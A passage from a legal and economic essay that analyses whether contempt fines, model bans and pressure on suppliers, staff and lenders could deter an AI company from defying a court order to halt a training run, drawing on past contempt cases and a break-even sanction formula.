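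Courts haven't gone further since then. In May 2025 a German court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public posts, and Meta started training a few days later. Neither of the two American lawsuits that ask for a general halt had produced an order by early December 2026.

### What moved them

The table leaves out the Cologne case because Meta had no order to obey.

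| Party | Ordered to | Pressure | Against its means | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynetics trust | Stop transfers | $3,000 a day each on trust and controller, then dissolution | Trust pleaded it had no assets | Defied the court for over a year, until dissolution |
| ZST | Show its records | $32.3 million share buyback, receiver, arrest warrants | Buyback about a third of reported assets | No reported compliance after six years |
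| Yonkers | Pass a housing law | Fine doubling from $100, capped at $1 million a day | Cap exceeded the city's daily budget | Complied 38 days after contempt finding |
| Twitter | Hand over data | Fine doubling from $50,000 | $350,000 against $40 billion | Complied 51 hours late |
| X in Brazil | Block accounts, name a representative | Fines, frozen accounts, national block | About $5 million, small for X | Complied; block lasted 39 days |
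| OpenAI in Italy | Stop using Italians' data | Possible fine | Up to 4% of revenue or €20 million | Withdrew ChatGPT almost at once |
| X in Ireland | No order; regulator sought one | Court application | No fine | Agreed within days |
| Meta in Brazil | Stop training on Brazilians' posts | $9,000 a day | Two seconds of revenue | Complied within weeks |
| Clearview in France | Stop collecting, delete photos | €20 million, then €100,000 a day | Large for a small company | No proof of compliance |

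The size of the fine alone is a poor predictor of compliance. Meta obeyed under a fine that was trivial for a company its size, while Clearview apparently ignored one that should have hurt. What a party must give up by obeying seems to matter more. Meta lost the use of one country's posts for two months. TransPerfect, which dropped its Nevada suit hours before the first $30,000 fine was due, gave up a dispute over about $65,000. In Yonkers, where the council faced angry voters and had offered up $30 million to avoid complying, the council gave in only when the fine threatened the city's ability to function.

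Whether a court could reach a party's assets better explains who complied. Clearview and ZST could hold out because their businesses were in countries whose courts didn't help. Yonkers, which couldn't move its budget abroad, and X, which had money in Brazilian banks, both complied. In Stream TV, the disputed property was shares in a Delaware company, and Laster simply reassigned them. Sidley's *Coordinated Contempt Leads to Unprecedented Remedy* treats that order as a reminder of how broad the court's powers are. The Developer's money and machines are mostly in the United States, so by this measure a court has strong leverage over it, although collecting the money can still take longer than finishing the run.

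The evidence on whether the threat of personal penalties brings compliance is mixed. The prospect of arrest brought the Zhongs' lawyer to court after five years, but the Zhongs still didn't comply. Lutin carried on despite a personal fine, and X responded to the reported threat against its representative by closing the office. None of these cases involved a wealthy chief executive whom the court could easily arrest and was threatening to jail that week. Such a threat might work very well on the Developer's chief executive, but these cases can't confirm it.

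X complied after losing a market, and OpenAI changed its practices to get ChatGPT back into Italy. A Delaware judge can't order every American internet provider to block the Developer's products, and would have trouble justifying a ban on products unrelated to the forbidden run. The closest equivalent is paragraph 8 of the sketched order, which would ban selling or using the new model, the one product the Developer had disobeyed the court to get.

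### The cases nobody hears about

Most companies that receive an injunction probably obey it on their lawyers' advice, so nobody files a contempt motion and no judge writes an opinion. The parties in the table mostly attracted attention because they resisted, so the table makes defiance look more common than it is. It could also make sanctions look less effective than they are, because a company that gives in after a warning letter rarely leaves a published record.

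The table is also biased in the other direction, because it would leave out a company that disobeyed secretly and got away with it. This matters more for a training run than for the Yonkers housing law, since everybody could see whether the council had passed that law.

These parties also had less to gain than the Developer. Deutsch's shares were worth $32.3 million at the price Laster set, and $20 billion is about 600 times that. Apple comes closer, with up to billions of dollars in App Store revenue at stake. It changed its rules only after a court found it in contempt, more than 15 months after the injunction took effect.

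The timing also differs. Yonkers would have had to keep refusing to pass a law indefinitely, and X would have stayed blocked for as long as it held out, so another month of defiance only meant more losses for both. The Developer, however, would have a finished model after 40 days, one day longer than Brazil's block on X and two days longer than Yonkers held out after the contempt finding.

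## Would sanctions deter a company that expects training to be worth more than the penalty?

Past cases can't show how heavy sanctions must be to deter a company with $20 billion at stake, but a simple formula gives a rough answer.

### The break-even sanction

The formula has four inputs:

- V is what the company gains by defying the order instead of obeying it. For the Developer this is $20 billion.
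- q is the chance that the court catches and sanctions the company.
- s is the share of the gain that the court then takes away, for example by banning the use of the new model.
- S is the cost of all the other sanctions, such as fines and legal bills.

A company that gets away with it keeps V. A company that doesn't keeps (1 − s)V and pays S. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities, defiance pays if

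(1 − qs)V > qS

| Chance of being caught and sanctioned (q) | Share of the gain removed (s) | Other sanctions needed to deter (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | $40 billion |
| 50% | 80% | $24 billion |
| 90% | 0 | $22.2 billion |
| 90% | 80% | $6.2 billion |
| 90% | 100% | $2.2 billion |

In the first row, the Developer has a 50% chance of being caught, and it keeps the model either way. The sanction has to be twice the gain to deter the Developer, because it expects to pay only half the time.

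The break-even sanction can also be written as V/q − sV, so each additional tenth of the gain that the court can take away lowers it by $2 billion, whatever the chance of getting caught. Raising that chance from 50% to 90% lowers it by almost $18 billion. The monitor described earlier would cost about $4.4 million. If it raised the chance of getting caught by that much, each dollar spent on it would lower the break-even sanction by roughly $4,000.

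At $13.9 million a day, the Developer would owe $557 million, which is less than the amount in every row. The doubling fine, capped at $1 billion a day, would total about $26 billion over 40 days. That would be enough for every row except the first, if the judge imposed the fine on the first day.

### What the formula leaves out

A q of 90% is optimistic, because somebody has to discover the run, a judge has to find contempt, and the finding has to survive an appeal. If each step has a 90% chance, q is 73%, and the $6.2 billion figure rises to $11.4 billion.

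The formula also assumes that the company can't avoid paying S once the court has caught it, but a coercive fine stops growing when the company complies. Suppose the Developer keeps training until somebody catches it and then stops immediately. If caught, it would lose the unfinished model and pay some legal fees and perhaps a day of fines. With a 90% chance of getting caught, it still has a 10% chance at $20 billion, which has an expected value of $2 billion.

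A daily fine, however steep, does little to discourage this plan because the Developer never intends to pay it for long. Consequences that remain after the training stops would discourage it, such as a criminal fine, a personal sanction, or the loss of customers' and lenders' trust. Based on the last row of the table, those consequences would have to cost the Developer about $2.2 billion.

The Developer may also have overestimated its gain. If the true figure is $10 billion, every figure in the last column halves. But the board will act on the gain it expects, so a judge who bases the sanctions on a lower estimate may set them too low to deter it.

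### Paying to disobey

This way of thinking goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that people commit offenses when the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment. He wanted offenders to pay for the harm they cause, even if that didn't deter every offense, so his ideal fine is roughly the harm divided by the chance of conviction. If disobedience does $50 million of harm and the court catches half the offenders, the fine should be $100 million. By Becker's reasoning, a company that expects to gain more than $50 million should then disobey.

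Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two Chicago law professors, applied similar reasoning to managers in 1982. They addressed economic regulations such as antitrust law, not violence or other acts that are wrong in themselves. In their view, the penalty for breaking such a rule measures how much lawmakers want companies to spend on obeying it, so managers should break the rule when that is profitable. Mokhiber's *Rotten to the Core*, a hostile account, gives the example of a FedEx truck that double-parks to make a delivery. New York City came close to formalizing this practice in 2004, when it began letting delivery companies pay reduced, preset parking fines if they stopped contesting their tickets.

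This view is easier to defend for a stop order than it sounds. Suppose the order protects a shareholder's right to vote on a reorganization, and the right is worth $50 million. If stopping the training run would cost the Developer hundreds of times that amount, the Developer could pay the shareholder $100 million to let it continue, and both would be better off than if the run stopped.

Courts themselves sometimes let a defendant pay to continue harmful conduct. In 1970 New York's highest court agreed that dust and vibration from a cement plant near Albany were harming the neighbors. But the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The court let it keep running if the owner paid the neighbors permanent damages, which the trial judge had put at $185,000.

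In the cement case, though, it was the judges, not the company, who chose that remedy. A plaintiff normally gets an injunction only after showing that money wouldn't be an adequate remedy, so a company that disobeys and offers money instead is rearguing a point it has already lost.

The reasoning also depends on knowing the harm. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, rejects the standard economic view, which he describes as resting on the idea that legal sanctions do or can redress whatever harm a business inflicts. If a judge stopped the run because the model might help cause a disaster, sensible estimates of the expected loss could range from $1 million to $10 billion, as calculated earlier. Becker's fine would vary just as widely, so it would give the judge almost no guidance.

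Elhauge also argues that managers have considerable legal discretion to sacrifice profits in the public interest. The Developer's directors could therefore give up $20 billion to obey a court without much fear of their shareholders. In any case, Delaware law forbids them to break the law for profit.

### Penalties fixed in advance

A sanction looks most like a price when a statute sets a maximum that a company can budget for. Three recent laws on frontier AI set such maximums.

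| Law | Maximum fine | When it applies | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 | 0.005% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 1, 2027 | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 | 7.5%, on revenue of $50 billion |

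The two state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down before she signed the bill.

Unlike the other penalties, the European fine grows with the company, but at $1.5 billion it is still only about a quarter of the $6.2 billion in the table. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. That power raises s in the formula and may deter a developer more than the fine does.

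None of these maximums limits what a Delaware judge can impose for contempt. The Developer would still cite them to argue that no judge should impose $500 million a day when California's lawmakers thought $1 million was enough. The plaintiff would answer that the statutes punish breaches of a general rule, whereas the Developer has defied an order addressed to it by name.

A small fine may deter less than no fine at all. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, six day-care centers in Haifa began charging parents about $3 for picking up their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for a service, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Corporations may respond differently from parents, but a board that is uneasy about defying a court might feel less so if it can treat the fine as a price.

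### Orders that aren't for sale

Judges reject the idea that a company can pay to disobey, and they can defeat it by continuing to raise the fine. When Laster fined Hone and its fund $1,000 a day, he said that Purvi Gandhi-Kapoor could seek further relief if the fine didn't work. She had told him that the companies were exploring an asset sale that would leave them insolvent. He let her investigate the possible sale quickly and said that a more detailed showing could justify a receiver if the companies kept ignoring the order.

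The board can't know how much it will pay for defying the order, because the judge can raise the contempt fine after the company acts. If the Developer's finance team budgets for $557 million and the company keeps training, the judge can raise the fine to $5 billion the following week.

The legal economist Robert Cooter drew a related distinction in 1984 between prices and sanctions. A price has to be accurate, because one that is too high discourages useful activity and one that is too low allows too much harm. A sanction for breaking a clear rule only has to be large enough to deter. If the judge threatens $60 billion when $25 billion would have been enough, and the Developer obeys, it pays nothing. The judge therefore doesn't need to know exactly what the model is worth. This works only if the order is clear, since a company facing a $60 billion fine under a vague order might also shut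 down training that the order allows.

The argument is persuasive only while the training run is still under way. Epic needed more than 15 months to get Apple held in contempt, and if the Developer expects even a tenth of that delay, it can treat the penalty as the price of defying the order.

### Can OpenAI and Anthropic afford it?

Raising a fine also adds no deterrence once the fine exceeds what the company can pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Someone who owns $1 million loses the same amount under a $100 million judgment as under a $1 million one, so such a person takes too little care and has little reason to buy insurance.

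Whether this protects a frontier developer depends on its finances, which became much clearer in autumn 2026. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a funding round that could raise up to $20 billion in all. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19 at an offer price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and it raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes the company's latest quarterly figures from its filing for the share sale.

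| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion at the offer price |
| Recent revenue | $50 billion a year, at the pace of late September | $17.0 billion in the third quarter |
| Money just raised | $11 billion, with up to $9 billion more expected | $81.3 billion |
| Commitments to pay for computing | Over $665 billion | $895.4 billion |
| Time to take in $13.9 million | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
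| Time to take in $20 billion | 146 days | 108 days |

Both companies could pay a $20 billion fine. A company with valuable shares can raise cash by selling more of them, and $20 billion of new shares would dilute Anthropic's owners by only about 1.3%. The money from Anthropic's listing would also cover the $40 billion in the first row of the earlier table, with about half left over.

A $40 billion fine would hurt, because the companies have already committed most of their money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and its computing commitments exceed 13 years of revenue at that quarter's pace. The fine would use up cash that Anthropic needs for chips and data centers, and it would probably lower the price at which the company could sell new shares.

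A rich company may also prefer bankruptcy to paying. In 1985 a Texas jury ordered Texaco to pay a rival oil company, Pennzoil, $10.53 billion for interfering with its purchase of Getty Oil. Texaco, one of the largest companies in the country, filed for bankruptcy in 1987, kept operating, and settled for $3 billion. An AI developer that owed a fine might do even better, because in a liquidation, federal bankruptcy law puts fines that don't compensate anyone behind the claims of ordinary creditors.

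Shavell's problem is much more serious when the sum at stake is the harm rather than the gain. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic cautions that the losses from a disaster caused by AI could be too large for any one insurance company to bear (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*) and describes liabilities that insurance may not cover (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A disaster costing $1 trillion would equal 20 years of OpenAI's revenue. A developer that expects to pay for harm only after it happens therefore has too little reason to prevent it. Shavell argued that rules imposed in advance have an advantage in this situation, and a stop order is such a rule.

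Ability to pay is a bigger problem for Becker's method than for Laster's. Becker's fine is based on the harm and may be impossible to pay, but the two largest American AI start-ups could pay a fine based on a $20 billion gain, as Laster's would be.

Fines are less able to deter smaller developers. A start-up with $3 billion and nothing else worth seizing cannot lose more than $3 billion to a fine. If it expected to gain $20 billion by defying the order, with a 90% chance of getting caught and losing 80% of that gain, the court would need a $6.2 billion fine to deter it. The same problem arises when a rich company trains its models through a subsidiary with few assets, unless the order also binds the parent.

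### Everyone else who has to cooperate

A company can't train a model without engineers, chips and money. Most of the engineers, suppliers and funders have much less to gain from the training run than the Developer does, so much smaller sanctions could deter them.

A cloud provider that rents the Developer 20,000 chips at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would take in about $58 million over 40 days. Even if all of this were profit and the provider had a 50% chance of avoiding a sanction, a sanction of about $115 million would make the rental unprofitable on average. That is less than 0.3% of the sanction needed to deter the Developer at the same odds.

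The provider may have more at stake than its rent, though. Microsoft, a major supplier of computing power to OpenAI, held about 27% of the company after its reorganization in October 2025. If a supplier owned 27% of the Developer, its share of the gain would be $5.4 billion. It would also have a large business to protect from a contempt finding.

Threats of personal sanctions might work better on engineers than on founders, because engineers have much less to gain from the training. If the Developer is worth $1.25 trillion, a model worth $20 billion adds 1.6% to its value. A founder with 2% of the company would gain $400 million. An engineer with $5 million in shares would gain about $80,000, which is poor compensation for a personal fine or a contempt finding that future employers can look up.

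Staff can also act on their own. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, many of whom joined because of its stated commitment to safety. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns of low morale and departures if employees come to feel the company isn't living up to its values. OpenAI's employees showed how powerful such a threat can be in November 2023, when more than 700 of roughly 770 threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman. He was back within five days. But they were defending their chief executive, and the Developer's staff might side with theirs against the court, especially if they own shares.

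An ordinary lender gets the same interest whether or not the new model succeeds, but it can lose a great deal if fines bankrupt the company. Loan agreements commonly let lenders demand early repayment if the borrower leaves a large judgment unpaid or breaks the law in a serious way. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, as Deutscher noted, and banks would hesitate to sell shares in a company openly in contempt. A listed company that concealed its defiance would also risk fraud claims from investors.

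Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. If a court banned the sale of the Developer's new model and three such marketplaces refused to list it, the Developer could lose much of the gain from training even if it ignored the ban.

It's harder to know how shareholders would react. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1.4% fall in the share price costs them more than $20 billion, and share prices often move by more than that in an hour. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the stock opened 34% above the offer price but was only about 14% above it by mid-afternoon, a difference of roughly $300 billion. A contempt finding that alarmed investors could therefore cost the Developer's owners more than the fine.

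Sanctions might also not alarm investors. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating a 2012 order about its users' privacy. Facebook's shares rose nearly 2% on the day the news broke. Investors had expected the fine, the company had already set aside $3 billion, and the settlement ended the uncertainty. If investors thought the Developer's new model was worth more than the sanctions, they might support the board's defiance.

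### A prize too big to fine

Some people who work on frontier AI think the first company to build far more capable systems will gain an enormous and lasting advantage, perhaps because the systems will speed up the research that produces their successors. Suppose the Developer's leaders value that advantage at $10 trillion and think finishing training now raises their chance of gaining it by one percentage point. Defiance is then worth $100 billion to them. If q is 50% and none of the gain is taken away, deterring them takes a penalty of $200 billion. If they think finishing now raises their chance by ten points, the penalty needed is $2 trillion, more than OpenAI or Anthropic was worth in the valuations above.

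A company might also believe that its lead protects the public. Its leaders could reason that a dangerous technology is coming whatever they do, and that a careful developer should get there before a careless one. By that reasoning, a stop order against one company would make the world less safe, since its rivals would keep training. People who believe this won't weigh a fine against profits, and may be proud to pay it as a sacrifice for the public good.

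A company may sincerely expect training to be worth more than the penalty. In its filing, Anthropic warns of "existential risks to society" and also looks forward to "an age of miracles". A company that takes both seriously could decide that almost any penalty is worth paying.

But frontier developers don't treat every week of training as too valuable to lose. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models for 11 days in autumn 2026 while its rivals continued. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. That promise is untested, but a company that cared only about winning wouldn't have made it.

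A company that expects a huge gain also has more to fear from some sanctions. Suppose the court's other sanctions take a fraction k of the gain instead of a fixed sum, for example because a longer ban on training sets back the company's next model. Replacing S with kV removes V from the formula, and defiance pays only if k is less than 1/q − s. With q at 90% and s at 80%, the other sanctions must take about 31% of the gain to deter the company, whether the gain is $20 billion or $2 trillion. Losing the model and development time can hurt a company more as its expected gain grows, unlike a fine set in dollars.

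A judge couldn't extend the ban simply to hurt the company, though, only to cancel the head start it gained by disobeying.

These sanctions would not deter leaders who care only that the technology is handled carefully and who trust only themselves to do so. To stop them, the court would have to make training impossible rather than penalize it. It could order the cloud provider to cut off the company's access to the machines, or put the computing clusters under a receiver.

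### Rescue by politicians

A company that expects politicians to step in will take a court's threats less seriously. In 1852 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company's bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling blocked steamboats and that the company had to raise or remove it. Congress stepped in that August with a law declaring the bridge lawful. When a storm blew the bridge down in 1854, Pennsylvania got a court order against rebuilding it in the same form, and the company did so anyway. In 1856 the Supreme Court dissolved the order and refused to punish anyone for contempt, though it let Pennsylvania collect its legal costs.

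State legislatures have also protected companies from the courts. In 2000 Florida set a $100 million cap on the security a company had to post to appeal certain verdicts. Two months later, a Miami jury ordered tobacco companies to pay $145 billion.

Delaware's lawmakers can act quickly when they worry about losing corporations. In early 2025, after several companies had left or threatened to leave, the state passed a law making it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling owners. The governor signed it 36 days after its introduction, within the Developer's 40 days. But the law did not apply to lawsuits already filed, and a law with a similar exception wouldn't help a company already under a stop order.

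Laster cited a 1951 ruling that Delaware's constitution guarantees the Court of Chancery a minimum of jurisdiction, which the legislature can't reduce unless people have an adequate remedy in an ordinary court of law. Lawmakers could change the law that the Developer had violated, but taking away the judge's power to enforce existing orders would be much harder to defend.

The federal government might want to help a developer whose models it uses, or whose loss would help China. In 2006 a federal judge in Virginia was considering whether to shut down much of the BlackBerry email service in the United States over patents. The Justice Department asked him to protect government users, and BlackBerry's maker settled for $612.5 million before he decided. Congress could go further and override the state law behind a stop order. That would be harder if the order rested on the Developer's own charter,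 because Congress generally leaves the internal affairs of corporations to the states.

A company can't count on the federal government's support, though. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Department of War when it filed to go public. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reported that the filing lists the company's conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors. A company in such a dispute might expect the government to welcome the stop order.

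Suppose the Developer sees a 30% chance that politicians will rescue it. If they would cancel only the fines and other costs, the $6.2 billion figure rises to $8.9 billion. If they would also let the company use the model, the chance of lasting sanctions falls from 90% to 63%, and the figure rises to $15.7 billion.

### A judge who doesn't want to ruin the company

The board may also doubt that the judge will carry out the threat. In Gandhi-Kapoor's case, Laster quoted a 1942 description of receivership for a solvent company as "an extraordinary, a drastic" and a "heroic" remedy. A judge would probably be at least as reluctant to impose a fine that could ruin a large employer as to appoint a receiver.

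Many lawyers think the Arthur Andersen case made prosecutors more willing to settle with large companies. In 2002 the government convicted the accounting firm of obstructing justice over the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose accounts it had audited. Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, fell apart, and little of it remained when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. When the British bank HSBC admitted in 2012 that it had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money, it paid $1.9 billion and avoided a conviction.

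If the Developer's board expects the judge to stop raising the fine at $5 billion, threats of a $20 billion fine won't change its decision. This is another reason to set the full schedule of increases in the first contempt order, since the fine then grows without a new ruling each time.

The judge has much less reason to hesitate about locking up the new model, because no customer has started using it and the employees can keep working on the company's existing products. A judge who is reluctant to impose a $20 billion fine might therefore be willing to lock up a model that the company expects to be worth just as much.
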